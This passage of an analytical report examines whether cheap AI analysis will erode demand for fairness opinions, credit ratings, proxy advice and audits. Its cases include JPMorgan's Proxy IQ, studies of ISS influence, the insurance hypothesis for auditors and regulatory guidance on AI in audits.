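The records could help or hurt the board. Shareholders who sue can often obtain the documents behind a decision, and a log showing that the board reran the valuation until it got the result it wanted would be damaging. Bankers' files carry the same risk. When the ambulance company Rural/Metro was up for sale in 2011, its adviser, RBC Capital Markets, hoped to lend money to the buyer and lowered its valuation so that the offer looked better. Delaware's courts ordered RBC to pay about 76 million dollars, a sum that a bank can at least afford.

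No board has much reason to be the first to replace a bank's fairness opinion with an AI valuation. Suppose the switch saves $1.8 million but raises the chance of a $100 million judgment by two percentage points. That adds $2 million to the expected loss, slightly more than the saving. The directors themselves have even less reason to switch, because the company keeps the saving while they have to answer the lawyers' questions. A few rulings in favour of boards that used AI would change this calculation.

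Boards may use AI valuations to supplement the bank's letter before they use them to replace it. Shareholders' lawyers can now use AI to test every assumption in a banker's presentation for a few hundred dollars. A board that never ran the same check could look careless, much as the Trans Union directors did. The law would then create demand for AI analysis as it did for fairness opinions, and boards would pay for both.

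### Credit ratings as a regulatory licence

Credit ratings got more direct help from the law. In the 1930s American bank regulators began to bar banks from buying bonds that the rating agencies considered speculative. Later rules used ratings to decide how much capital brokers and insurers needed and what money market funds could buy. The law professor Frank Partnoy argued that the agencies had come to sell "regulatory licences". A borrower pays for a good rating because it determines who may buy the bonds, even if investors learn nothing from it. That would explain how the agencies kept their customers after failures such as Enron, the energy company whose debt they rated investment grade until days before its bankruptcy in 2001.

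The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, decided which agencies' ratings counted for regulatory purposes. In 2003 it added DBRS, a Canadian agency, to a list that then contained only Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch. The approval gave DBRS's analysts no new information about borrowers, but it allowed regulated investors to count DBRS's ratings. A borrower that DBRS rated more highly than its rivals did could therefore hope to attract new buyers for its debt. If the approval lowered such a borrower's interest rate, the fall would measure the value of the approval separately from the value of the analysis.

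In 2010, after the financial crisis, Congress told federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules, but borrowers went on paying for ratings. Investors may have valued the information all along. It is hard to be sure, because many other rules still depend on ratings. State insurance regulators use them to set capital requirements, and many pension and bond funds have their own rules that allow only investment-grade debt.

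An AI system can assess a borrower for a few dollars, but its grade meets none of these requirements. A new agency would have to register with the SEC and then persuade thousands of funds to add its name to their contracts. Private rules like these can keep an adviser in business for years after the government stops requiring its opinion.

### How proxy advice became a safe choice

Proxy advice is a better test, because its legal support weakened around the time a large customer replaced its advisers with AI. Shareholders of listed companies vote every year on directors, executive pay and proposals from other shareholders. Asset managers cast most institutional votes, on behalf of the clients whose money they invest. Two firms that advise them how to vote, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, had around 97 percent of the proxy advice market by 2024, according to figures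 cited by Banking Dive.

Brian Daly, who runs the SEC division that oversees asset managers, traced how this came about in a speech to New York lawyers on 8 January 2026, *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting* (Daly, 2026). He began with the Avon Letter of 1988, in which the Department of Labor took the position that managing a pension plan's shares includes voting them, for the exclusive benefit of the plan's members. In 2003 the SEC adopted a similar principle for asset managers generally. Under the SEC's rule, a manager with authority to vote must have policies reasonably designed to ensure that it votes in its clients' best interests, and must deal with conflicts of interest (Asaro, Altman and colleagues, *SEC Investment Management Director Questions 'Vote-All' Proxy Practices and Adviser Reliance*).

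Neither document required managers to vote every share or to hire anyone, but most adopted a policy of voting on everything, which could show that they took the duty seriously. Asaro and colleagues report Daly's view that managers often keep voting because abstaining looks riskier for compliance.

The SEC's staff then made outside advice look even safer by issuing no-action letters, in which they tell a firm that they will not recommend enforcement against a particular practice. In these letters, the staff indicated that a manager could avoid its own conflicts of interest by handing its voting to a proxy adviser. For example, a manager that runs a company's pension plan has a reason not to vote against that company's executives. Daly said that managers came to do the same for ordinary votes, where they had no conflict to avoid, and that the SEC was too slow to intervene. The SEC has since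 withdrawn the letters.

Daly conceded that the SEC's past actions may have led managers to treat proxy advice as "a de facto regulatory safe harbor", a practice that protects those who follow it from regulators. He added that managers also saw it as the cheapest way to vote on everything. AI directly affects only this second reason for buying it.

The saving is large because there are so many meetings to research. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *2025 Investment Stewardship Report* (2026) reports 100,672 proposals at 10,182 meetings in one year. If each meeting took ten hours of research, the firm would need about 57 people, each working 1,800 hours a year. When hundreds of investors share the cost of that research, each pays far less, and they can also say that they followed a recognised expert.

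### JPMorgan replaces its proxy advisers

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against "foreign-owned and politically motivated" proxy advisers. Deutsche Börse, a German exchange company, owns ISS, and a Canadian private equity firm owns Glass Lewis. The order accused the advisers of pursuing political agendas on issues such as diversity and climate. It directed the SEC to consider revising or rescinding its rules on proxy voting, and to examine whether investors who vote through the same adviser form a "group" under securities law. Investors in a group have to add their holdings together when they report large stakes, and can face restrictions on trading.

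Less than four weeks later, JPMorgan announced that it would stop using proxy advisers for votes at American companies. An internal AI system called Proxy IQ would analyse data from more than 3,000 annual meetings. Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues write in *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* that the system would also give portfolio managers recommendations, which had been the proxy advisers' job. The bank told clients in a memo quoted by Banking Dive that, because of AI, it no longer needed outsiders to gather data or recommend votes on American companies.

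Wells Fargo followed later in January, replacing ISS with an internal service that runs on technology from Broadridge, a company that handles much of the paperwork of shareholder voting. According to Banking Dive, Broadridge also supplies data and research for the service and can execute the votes, so Wells Fargo partly replaced one outside supplier with another. Romanek notes in *Second Institutional Investor Stops Using Proxy Advisors* that the change does not cover Wells Fargo's mutual funds, because a separate company, Allspring, votes their shares.

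News reports gave very different figures for the assets involved, mostly because they described different parts of JPMorgan.

| Entity | Amount | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| J.P. Morgan Asset & Wealth Management | 7.3 trillion dollars | All client assets, end of 2025 |
| J.P. Morgan Asset & Wealth Management | 4.9 trillion dollars | Assets it manages, end of 2025 |
| J.P. Morgan Asset Management, part of the above | 4.3 trillion dollars | Assets it manages, end of 2025 |
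| Spectrum, the platform that hosts Proxy IQ | Over 3 trillion dollars | Assets managed on it, end of 2024 |
| Wells Fargo | 2.5 trillion dollars | Client assets |

Torrenzano (2026), in *Jamie Dimon's bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow*, attributed more than $7 trillion to the asset management unit, but that figure belongs to the larger division. The law firm Paul, Weiss put the unit at about $4 trillion, close to the company's own number. All of these totals overstate what Proxy IQ votes on, because they include bonds and cash. The asset management unit had about $1.3 trillion in its equities category, which covers companies worldwide.

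### What AI did and what it left to people

JPMorgan began to drop its proxy advisers before Proxy IQ or the executive order existed. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, had complained about them for years. *Proxy Advisors* (2026) mentions that the advisers had recommended that JPMorgan's own shareholders vote against his pay and against his serving as both chief executive and chairman. In his 2024 letter to shareholders, Dimon announced that the bank's asset management arm would reduce the advisers' influence, and the arm planned to remove their recommendations from its internal systems by the end of that year. J.P. Morgan Asset Management reports that from the 2025 voting season, its investment teams no longer saw the recommendations.

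In 2026 JPMorgan replaced the proxy advisers' research and data with AI that reads and summarises company filings. AI did not replace ISS's opinion on how to vote, because JPMorgan had already stopped consulting it. The AI saves a lot of analysis, and JPMorgan probably could not have dropped the research so quickly without it. But the stewardship team, which handles voting and talks to companies, grew by seven people in 2025, to 31.

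JPMorgan still pays proxy advisers in the United States for cases where it has a conflict of interest or where rules require it to delegate the vote. In a conflict, even a perfect analysis from Proxy IQ would not help, because JPMorgan owns the system and the recommendation has to come from an outside party.

Everywhere else, JPMorgan votes in its own name. Its report on 2025, before the full switch, describes one such vote. JPMorgan's staff met Tesla four times before the vote on a pay plan that could give the company's chief executive as much as 1 trillion dollars. They objected that the first target for Tesla's value required growth of only 7 percent a year, and that the plan would dilute other shareholders by 12 percent. They still voted for it and published their reasons. Clients who think this was a mistake can hold JPMorgan responsible. Proxy IQ may now prepare such decisions, but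 JPMorgan has not suggested that the system is responsible for them.

Torrenzano, who runs a communications firm, warns that JPMorgan may be replacing the old gatekeepers with itself. That would be more worrying if JPMorgan sold Proxy IQ's recommendations to others. A small manager can't hire 31 specialists, so it would probably buy a finished AI service from a vendor. That vendor would in effect be a proxy adviser, and if hundreds of managers followed its model, regulators could object to their identical votes as they do now.

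J.P. Morgan Asset Management's April 2026 report covers only votes cast in 2025, so it serves as a baseline for judging Proxy IQ. In 2025 the firm opposed management on 10.5 percent of all proposals worldwide and on 15 percent of management's pay proposals. Cooley expected data on large investors' votes in the 2026 season to appear in September. A fair comparison would use only American companies and match similar proposals, since opposition could also rise because boards had asked for more. It would also help to know how often portfolio managers overrule the system. If they almost never do, its recommendations have become the default, as ISS's once were at many firms.

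### Did ISS lose influence?

If AI and politics had ended proxy advisers' influence over shareholder votes, their recommendations should have mattered less in 2026. Teneo's *Staying Alive* (2026), published in July, tested this on S&P 500 companies that held annual meetings between January and June. Teneo compared average support for proposals where ISS sided with management and where it did not, reasoning that the gap would have shrunk since 2025 if ISS had lost influence.

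| Type of vote | Gap in 2025 (percentage points) | Gap in 2026 | How often ISS went against management, 2025 and 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executive pay | 26 | 28 | 9.2 and 8.3 percent |
| Social proposals | 18 | 24 | 15 and 13 percent |
| Environmental proposals | None to measure | 30 | 0 and 6 percent |
| Governance proposals | 35 | 23 | 55 and 66 percent |
| Directors without a rival candidate | 13.3 | 12.6 | 2.5 and 3.0 percent |

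Teneo concluded that ISS's influence had not waned, but the results are mixed, and the environmental figure comes from only two proposals that ISS supported. Teneo also sells companies advice on governance and investor relations, and its clients have more reason to pay for that advice if they believe ISS still matters.

The bigger difficulty is that the gap measures correlation. ISS may persuade investors, or it may object to the same things they do. In the table, the gap grew for pay and social proposals, where ISS opposed management less often, and shrank for governance proposals and directors, where it opposed management more often. We would expect this pattern even if ISS had no influence and had only become more selective about opposing management on the first group and less selective on the second.

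An invented example shows why. Investors who never read ISS's reports vote on ten pay plans, giving eight good ones 95 percent support, a doubtful one 80 percent and a bad one 60 percent. If ISS opposes the doubtful plan and the bad one, those two average 70 percent and the other eight 95, a gap of 25 points. If it opposes only the bad plan the next year, that plan still gets 60 percent and the other nine average about 93, so the gap widens to 33 points although no investor has changed a vote. Teneo itself suggests that ISS was more cautious in close cases, and that its objections came closer to what investors already thought.

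Other reviews of the season don't settle the matter. Cooley found that in the Russell 3000, a much broader index, pay plans that ISS backed averaged 94.4 percent support and those it opposed averaged 73.5 percent. Among technology companies, the gap narrowed from 26 points to 22. Cooley notes that such figures show correlation, not causation. Westcott (2026), in *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review*, written for the advisory firm Alliance Advisors, interprets similar numbers in the opposite way from Teneo. Average support for pay plans that ISS opposed rose from 72.6 to 74 percent, which Westcott takes as a sign that ISS's influence is receding. But support for all pay plans also rose, from 90.6 to 91.4 percent, after a strong year for share prices. That general rise could explain much of the increase Westcott cites.

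None of these comparisons could have detected JPMorgan's departure. Its teams had stopped seeing ISS's recommendations by the 2025 season, so its votes were already independent in the year Teneo used as its baseline. A single manager holding 2 percent of every company could also shrink the gap by at most 2 points, even if it went from always following ISS to ignoring it completely. To measure influence, researchers should compare how often each investor agreed with ISS before and after it stopped buying the advice.

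### AI, politics and a weaker duty to vote

JPMorgan credited AI in its memo for the decision to drop its proxy advisers, but the order of events suggests that the bank already wanted to drop them and AI made it practical. Political pressure probably affected the timing, and it made the announcement safer. By January 2026, managers were expected to justify keeping their advisers, whereas a manager that dropped them in 2015 would have had to explain to the SEC why its own judgement was good enough.

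Daly's speech, the day after news of the switch, made relying on proxy advisers look somewhat riskier legally and using AI somewhat safer. He warned that managers whose votes on contested matters closely match an adviser's standard policy may not be exercising their own judgement, and he raised the possibility that they form a group. Asaro and colleagues call this a sharp departure from the SEC's earlier guidance, and doubt that investors who don't know of each other's votes could be acting together. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026) reports that in the same speech Daly called AI tools "a compelling opportunity" for managers facing large numbers of votes. He wanted human oversight and auditable records, and said that AI should not replace human judgement. Compliance departments pay attention to speeches like this even though they aren't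 rules.

JPMorgan's switch away from proxy advisers covered only American shares. Cooley's *First Institutional Investor to Stop Using Proxy Advisors?* points out that the bank might still use their recommendations for foreign shares. AI can also read Japanese or German filings, so if it were the whole explanation, we might expect the change to reach other countries soon. American politics explains the limit well, but so does the simpler explanation that JPMorgan built its research system for the United States first. If the bank stops using their recommendations for foreign shares too over the next few years, without similar political pressure abroad, the case for AI as the main cause will be stronger.

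Several states have tried to make proxy advice more expensive. Westcott reports that more than a dozen have pursued laws, most of which would require proxy advisers to disclose a written financial analysis when they recommend voting against a board. Federal courts have blocked the laws in Texas, Indiana and Kansas, at least for ISS and Glass Lewis, which argued that the laws violate free speech. Smaller advisers have complied. As You Sow responded to the Texas law by temporarily siding with management on every vote at Texas companies. AI could make the required analyses cheap to write, which would help proxy advisers as much as their customers.

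The SEC went further on 1 December 2026, confirming in new guidance that asset managers need not vote every share (Almazora, 2026, *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*). If the manager fully explains the arrangement, its client can agree that the manager will never vote, or will vote only on certain matters such as mergers. The manager can also copy the proportions in which other shareholders vote, or let the fund's own investors choose. The SEC considers these options particularly relevant to index funds, which hold whatever is in an index and compete on low fees. Two days later its chairman, Paul Atkins, reminded managers that they remain responsible for their voting decisions even when they use a proxy adviser (EconoTimes, 2026, *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes*).

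This guidance threatens proxy advisers in a way that Proxy IQ does not, because a manager that has agreed not to vote needs no recommendations, even free ones from an AI system. The effect may take years to appear, because the SEC assumes that a contract giving a manager broad discretion includes the right to vote, so firms that want to stop voting will have to say so explicitly.

Investors who can choose how their fund's shares are voted may still want someone's advice. At Vanguard, the large index-fund company, 507,000 people had picked a voting policy for their funds by the end of July 2026, up from 82,000 a year earlier. Weighted by assets, only 1 percent chose to copy other shareholders' votes, while 38 percent, the largest share, chose to follow the recommendations of each company's board. Those recommendations are free, but they come from directors whose jobs and pay are among the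 matters being voted on.

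## Audits: an opinion the law requires from a firm that can be sued

A listed company must have an auditor, whereas an asset manager can drop its proxy adviser and a board can sell a company without a fairness opinion. The law also limits who can give an audit opinion, and investors can sometimes sue the firm that gave it. If legal rules protect any of the five professions from AI, they should protect auditors.

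### What an auditor signs

An audit ends with a short written opinion. The auditor states that the company's financial statements present its finances fairly in all material respects or, in the British wording, give a true and fair view. An error is material if it could change the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. For a company with a profit of $100 million, many auditors would treat errors above about $5 million as material.

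Auditors offer "reasonable assurance" in their opinion, a high degree of confidence but not a guarantee. They usually test only some of the transactions and depend partly on documents from the company. They don't say whether managers run the business well or the shares are worth their price. An auditor who finds a material error that managers refuse to correct has to say so in the opinion. Such an opinion alarms lenders, so managers usually correct the figures first, and outsiders never learn that an earlier version was wrong.

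In the United States, listed companies must file annual accounts audited by a firm registered with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal. The firm signs the opinion and discloses the name of the partner in charge. Britain requires an audit of most companies above a certain size, listed or not, and the partner in charge signs in their own name on the firm's behalf. In both countries the auditor must be independent of the client. An AI system therefore can't sign an audit opinion, and neither can the client's finance director, however accurate her figures are.

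### Why investors might want an audit anyway

Managers know more about a company than its owners do, and honest managers lose money if they can't prove their honesty. Suppose half of all companies are worth 100 million dollars each, and the other half are worth 60 million but have accounts that look just as good. Investors who can't tell them apart will pay 80 million for any of them. The owners of a sound company would willingly spend 1 million on an audit that raised the price to 100 million. For this reason, theory predicts that companies would choose to have audits even if the law didn't require them, as Dedman, Kausar and Lennox note in *The Demand for Audit in Private Firms*.

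Governments require audits mainly because people who don't pay for them also benefit. Clive Lennox makes this argument in *Voluntary Versus Mandatory audits*, an article for Singapore's accountancy institute, ISCA. A bank or a future shareholder can use a company's audited accounts for free, so the company may buy less auditing than would be best for everyone. He adds that the argument is weak for a small private company whose accounts few outsiders rely on. A mandate also prevents lenders from seeing which companies would have chosen an audit.

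Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, was more sceptical in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). He argued that auditing had spread through British public life, including hospitals and universities, without much evidence that it worked. Auditors often check whether an organisation has procedures and keeps records, and organisations respond by producing records that auditors can check. In Power's view, the ritual mostly provides comfort. Because nobody can easily observe what an audit achieves, a scandal tends to produce calls for more auditing.

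If audits work by giving investors information that managers already have, an AI system that reads every transaction makes an audit more valuable. But if Power is right, AI mostly makes the paperwork cheaper, and people will still need a recognised firm to perform the ritual before they feel reassured.

### What happened when small British companies could stop

A change in British law made it possible to separate the legal requirement to have an audit from the signal a company sends by choosing one. *Voluntary audits versus mandatory audits* (Lennox and Pittman, 2011) studied 5,139 small private companies that all had to have an audit in 2003 but could choose whether to have one in 2004.

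| | Kept the audit | Dropped the audit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies | 3,440 (67 percent) | 1,699 (33 percent) |
| Average audit fee in 2003 | 5,680 pounds | 4,270 pounds |
| Credit ratings in 2004 | Improved | Got worse |

The companies that kept their audits are more informative because an auditor checked their accounts in both years, so better checking can't explain their higher ratings. The improvement remained after Lennox and Pittman allowed for changes in the economy and in each company's size and performance. These companies were now choosing to be audited, and the rating agency evidently took this as a good sign. The downgrades are harder to interpret because a company that dropped its audit both sent a bad signal and gave lenders accounts that nobody independent had checked.

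The result is evidence against an extreme version of Power's view, in which outsiders learn nothing from an audit. It doesn't show how much the auditors' work improved the accounts, since the higher ratings came from the decision to keep the audit. A better rating also doesn't prove that a company got a cheaper loan.

The fees give a rough idea of how much of this market depended on the law. In 2003, the 1,699 companies that were about to drop their audits paid about 7.3 million pounds for them, out of 26.8 million for the whole sample. If the other companies' fees stayed the same, spending fell by 27 percent in the first year. More companies may have dropped their audits later, once they saw that their banks didn't object. Listed companies, which have many more outside investors, would probably be less willing to go without an audit.

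The companies that left had also paid less for their audits while the mandate lasted, even after adjustment for company size and audit firm. Lennox concludes that they had been trying to minimise the cost. A client like this wants only the signature, so it will welcome any AI tool that the regulator allows and that makes the audit cheaper.

Cheaper audits could still work as a signal, because a company with false figures would still risk exposure. If the average fee fell from 4,270 pounds to 427, a company that refused an audit could no longer plausibly say it did so to save money. Lenders might then treat a refusal more harshly than they did in 2004.

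### Does an audit include insurance?

When a company with false accounts collapses, it usually has little left to pay its shareholders. The audit firm may have more, in its partners' capital and its insurance. According to the insurance hypothesis in accounting research, part of a company's share price reflects the chance of recovering losses from the auditor. Investors would then be paying for the auditor's liability, separately from anything the audit reveals.

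Laventhol and Horwath, then one of the largest American accounting firms, went bankrupt in 1990 while facing many lawsuits. Menon and Williams (1994) found that its clients' share prices fell on the news and did not recover when the companies appointed new auditors.

After Laventhol went bankrupt, investors who found mistakes in accounts it had already signed would have a harder time getting compensation, even though the accounts themselves hadn't changed. A new auditor could check the next year's figures but wouldn't have to pay for errors in the old ones. If investors had valued only the checking, prices should have recovered once a replacement arrived. Menon and Williams therefore thought that investors had valued being able to sue the auditor.

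The right to sue an auditor should matter more to shareholders of struggling companies than to shareholders of healthy ones. In an invented example, a healthy company worth $200 million has a 1 percent chance of hiding an error that would cost its shareholders $50 million, and they could expect to recover a fifth of the loss from the auditor. Their right to sue is worth $100,000, or 0.05 percent of the company's value. If a struggling company worth $50 million has a 20 percent chance of the same loss, the right is worth $2 million, or 4 percent of the company's value.

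From 2002 to 2005, while the US Department of Justice was investigating tax shelters that KPMG had sold, news reports suggested the firm might face criminal charges that could destroy it. *The Insurance Hypothesis* (2013) found that the share prices of KPMG's audit clients fell when charges looked more likely and rose on reports of a settlement. Clients in financial distress or at greater risk of lawsuits appeared to account for these movements. The case is useful because the investigation concerned tax advice and so provided little information about the quality of KPMG's audits.

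The falls in both cases could have other explanations. Laventhol's lawsuits may have made investors doubt the accounts it had signed, and its clients had to spend time and money finding another auditor. The lack of a recovery is also weaker evidence than it seems, because listed companies must have an auditor. Investors knew from the start that each client would appoint a new one, so they may have learned nothing when it did. In the KPMG case, companies with other auditors also lost value when news of a grand jury investigation broke. Investors in those companies could still sue the companies' auditors, but they may have feared that only three large audit firms would be left.

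Evidence from a third firm, Ernst & Young, is weak. Pacini and Hillison, in *Client-firm market reaction to regulatory action against a major accounting firm*, studied how its clients' share prices reacted to news that California might revoke the firm's licence over its audit of Lincoln Savings and Loan. They found only limited evidence that prices fell.

### A scandal in a country where nobody sued auditors

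The most serious challenge to the insurance hypothesis comes from Japan. *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation* (Skinner and Srinivasan, 2012) examines ChuoAoyama, then PwC's Japanese affiliate and one of the country's largest audit firms. Investors in Japan had almost no way to sue auditors, so they had little insurance to lose.

ChuoAoyama audited Kanebo, a cosmetics company that had overstated its income by about 200 billion yen, or 1.9 billion dollars, over five years. Prosecutors charged three of the firm's auditors, who admitted taking part in the fraud. In May 2006 the regulator ordered the firm to stop auditing for two months from July. About a quarter of its clients left for other auditors. Larger companies and those with more room to grow were more likely to leave, as we would expect if they needed investors to trust their accounts.

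Skinner and Srinivasan checked whether these clients were following their usual partners to new firms. Among those that left between May and July 2006, none had the same partner signing before and after the move. Many of those that left in 2007 did, but by then a second scandal had forced the firm to close. The 2006 group therefore seems to have left to escape the firm's reputation. ChuoAoyama lost part of its reputational bond without having to pay investors anything.

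The effect on share prices was smaller. Skinner and Srinivasan found a slight but statistically significant fall, but warned that its effect was hard to isolate because the news came out over a long period. *Stock market reactions to audit failure in Japan* (Numata and Takeda, 2010) also found that the firm's clients lost value.

So an audit firm's reputation matters to clients even where nobody can sue the firm. The right to sue may still be valuable in America, where investors have it. Its value also varies with the law. In Britain, the House of Lords ruled in *Caparo v Dickman* (1990) that auditors generally owe no legal duty to people who rely on a company's accounts when they buy its shares. A new audit firm with a few partners and very good AI would need a record that investors trusted, and in America it would probably also need enough money or insurance to pay a large claim.

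### How auditors use AI in 2026

In summer 2026, *AI-related risks in audit* by ACCA, a professional body for accountants, described the use of AI in audits as still accelerating. KPMG's AI tools help its staff assess risks, design tests and write up the results, according to The Irish Times' *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings*. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in Britain, gives two other examples in *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026): summarising board minutes and reviewing contracts to test whether a company has recorded its revenue correctly.

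The law firm DAC Beachcroft thinks these tools are moving from experiments to live audits, but that much of the market is waiting to see what they cost and how regulators react. According to a PCAOB staff paper cited by CalCPA, the professional body for accountants in California, auditors of American listed companies used generative AI mostly for research and administrative work, such as drafting memos, and had only begun to use it to test the figures themselves.

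AI can let auditors examine every record instead of a sample. If 50 of a company's 100,000 invoices are fake, an auditor who checks 100 at random has about a 5 percent chance of finding any, even if she recognises every fake she sees. An AI system that reads all 100,000 and catches 60 percent of the fakes will find 30.

But if the system also wrongly flags 1 percent of the genuine invoices, someone has to check about 1,030 items. The audit is still much better, but at ten minutes per item, the checking takes about 172 hours, compared with 17 hours for the original sample. Better software or a second AI system could remove most of the false alarms.

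### What the human who signs must do

American rules don't yet treat AI as a special case. According to CalCPA, the PCAOB has amended two standards to cover software that analyses electronic information, and the changes apply to audits for calendar year 2026. Auditors must judge whether the information they obtain or process with this software is relevant and reliable. If the software flags unusual items, they must investigate whether these indicate an error in the accounts or a weakness in the company's controls.

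The partner in charge also has duties that apply whatever tools the team uses. Under amendments described in the Federal Register (2024), the partner must exercise due professional care in supervising and reviewing the audit. From 15 December 2026, a separate standard, QC 1000, will govern how the firm controls the quality of its work (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB shares questions and answers resource on QC 1000*).

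PCAOB inspectors have already criticised firms over AI. The problems CalCPA describes mostly concern software that looks for suspicious entries in a company's books. Some firms had not recorded how they set up the software, what data it used or how they dealt with false alarms. Failing to record this breaches the standard even if the software's results were correct. This fits Power's argument, since the inspectors were checking the record of the work. They also have a practical reason to check it, because without a record nobody can tell whether a firm reached the right result through care or luck.

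Documentation could use up some of the time that AI saves. A PCAOB board member warned that if inspectors demand too much documentation, AI could become more expensive to defend than checking samples by hand. Board member Christina Ho said in November 2025 that the PCAOB had fallen behind on technology and that firms needed clear guidance, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025).

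The PCAOB's chairman, Jim Logothetis, thinks AI can do only part of an auditor's job, as Hood (2026) reports in *PCAOB's Logothetis*. His view is a forecast but also partly a statement of policy, since his board writes the standards that determine which parts a person must do.

In Britain, the FRC insists that the human auditor, meaning the firm and the people it authorises to sign, is always accountable, even when AI is used. Its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) is more flexible about what those people do. It defines a human in the loop as someone who directs, authorises or reviews an AI system's actions or outputs while it runs. Under that definition, a person could set the system's goal and review its work at a few chosen points without approving every step.

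The FRC also accepts that firms may review a tool's output less extensively if it performs well in tests and staff know how to use it. A firm may tolerate more mistakes from an AI tool than from the old method, as long as the overall risk of missing a material error in the accounts is lower. In the invoice example, a tool that misses 40 percent of fakes may be acceptable because a sample misses nearly all of them.

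The guidance does warn that people may trust AI too readily or misunderstand what it has done. For example, an auditor might ask a tool to find and summarise any leases in a set of contracts, then treat its answer as a summary of the contracts as a whole. She could miss other obligations that belong in the accounts even though the tool did what she asked.

International standards seem unlikely to force a sharp change soon. At discussions held by the body that writes them, participants broadly agreed that the existing quality rules are a strong foundation for managing new technology, including AI (CAQ, *Public Policy and Technical Alert*, 2026).

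### How jurors and auditors react to AI evidence

The partner who signs also has to think about how a jury would view an AI-assisted audit. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the effect of independence conflicts* (Libby and Witz, 2024) reports two experiments in which people acting as jurors judged an audit firm's liability. The experiments varied whether a human auditor or an AI system carried out the procedures, and whether the firm had been careful to appear independent of its client.

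Appearing too close to a client did less damage to the firm when AI had done the work. Jurors saw the auditor as more objective and lost less trust in the audit. In *Artificial Intelligence in Auditing*, a summary for practitioners, Libby and Witz suggest that AI might help firms stay on good terms with clients and still look unbiased.

That may help audit firms and hurt investors. An AI system has no personal ties to the client, but the partner who decides what it examines and how to act on its findings may have them. If jurors overlook this, firms will have less reason to stay independent of their clients.

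Jurors can also hold the use of AI against an auditor. Data analysis often turns up more unusual items than an audit team can investigate. Olvera, Kipp and colleagues (2020) found that jurors saw more negligence when AI chose which ones to investigate than when members of the audit team did. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, since jurors may welcome a machine where they suspect favouritism but want a person to decide what the firm can safely leave unchecked.

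In an older experiment, real jurors considered an invented lawsuit over a failed audit. They held an auditor who had overruled a highly reliable decision aid more responsible than one who had used no aid, and were more lenient towards an auditor who had followed the aid's advice. Partners who sign audits may therefore feel safer agreeing with a good AI system even when they have doubts, although regulators want them to use their own judgement.

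Auditors sometimes make the opposite mistake and trust AI too little. Experimental work on complicated estimates, such as the value of an asset that rarely trades, has found that distrust of algorithms can make auditors discount evidence that contradicts management's figure. The figure could then stand even though AI had found the problem. Moone (2026), in *Study: How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice*, notes that some experienced auditors who are unfamiliar with AI may be less willing to accept information from it. They are also the people most likely to be in charge of an audit. The research Moone describes suggests that self-affirmation, in which people reflect on values that matter to them, makes auditors more willing to use advice from AI.

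### KPMG asks for a discount

KPMG International, the company that coordinates KPMG's national firms, has to buy an audit too, and its auditor is Grant Thornton UK. In 2025 KPMG International told Grant Thornton to pass on its savings from AI and threatened to find another auditor if it didn't get a significantly lower fee, according to people cited by The Irish Times. The fee fell 14 percent, from $416,000 for 2024 to $357,000 for 2025. KPMG would have paid in sterling, so the reduction in pounds may have been slightly different.

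Besides citing AI, KPMG argued that its books were fairly simple and that Grant Thornton knew them well after several years, so we can't attribute the whole 14 percent cut to AI. Even if we could, the cut would be modest. A 90 percent saving on tasks that make up only about 16 percent of the fee would be enough to justify it.

KPMG was also an unusually strong negotiator, because its finance chief had been an audit partner for many years and knew roughly how much work the audit needed. A large multinational can less easily threaten to switch auditors, because few firms can audit it and some of them may be ineligible if they already sell it other services. It also can't threaten to go without an audit.

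Both firms defended their prices when the story came out. Grant Thornton said its fees reflect the cost of both its people and its technology, and may change as those costs do. KPMG International, which had been less accepting of such arguments as a customer, said AI can create efficiencies but also costs money to develop and run, and that its most powerful effect on audits will probably be better quality.

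### Fees across the market

Wider data don't yet show audit prices falling. Ideagen Audit Analytics, which tracks companies' disclosures, found that average audit fees in Europe had risen over the previous year in every country but one, according to The Irish Times. The survey came out in November 2025, so it mostly predates the AI tools that firms used in 2026, but it is still better evidence about the market than a single discount to a well-informed client.

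Audit fees can rise even when AI saves work. Imagine an audit that takes 10,000 hours, of which juniors work 6,000 at 120 dollars an hour and senior staff work 4,000 at 320. The total is 2,000,000 dollars. If AI removes half of the juniors' hours, the firm saves 360,000 dollars. If it then charges 400,000 for the technology, the fee rises by 2 percent although the hours have fallen by 30 percent. Inflation, new accounting rules or a more complicated business could raise the fee further, even if AI saved more hours than this.

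Staff numbers are also hard to interpret. The Irish Times has reported that firms like KPMG have slowed graduate recruitment in Britain. But these firms also hire graduates for tax and consulting, where demand may have fallen for reasons unrelated to AI, and they can move audit work to cheaper countries. So we can't infer from the slowdown how many people now work on a typical audit, or how much of any change is due to AI.

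Audit hours would be a better measure. South Korean companies have to disclose how many hours their auditors worked, so researchers could compare the same company's audits before and after its audit firm adopted an AI tool. They would also need to track errors in the accounts, because fewer hours could mean either better tools or less care.

The law requires every listed company to get an audit opinion each year, which fixes the number of opinions but not the hours, staff or price. Regulators require enough supervision and review for a person to take responsibility for the result, but how much is enough depends on professional judgement and can fall as the tools improve. Prices will then depend on whether rival firms pass their savings on to clients, as Grant Thornton did under pressure.

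Junior auditors are the most exposed. They do much of the checking and learn to audit by doing it. The FRC names the erosion of human expertise as a risk but leaves it out of its guidance, which covers only the quality of individual audits. Firms could probably save money for years by hiring fewer trainees before finding that they had too few people who knew enough to sign an audit opinion.

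## The argument that cheap analysis will shrink these markets

No law requires a company to hire a strategy consultant, so if cheap analysis shrinks any of the five professions, it should shrink consulting early. The argument that it will shrink consulting has four steps.

1. AI systems can analyse a business problem well enough to replace the adviser's analysis.
2. Clients can get that analysis themselves, without an adviser.
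3. Advisers charge for their analysts' hours, so fees fall as the hours disappear.
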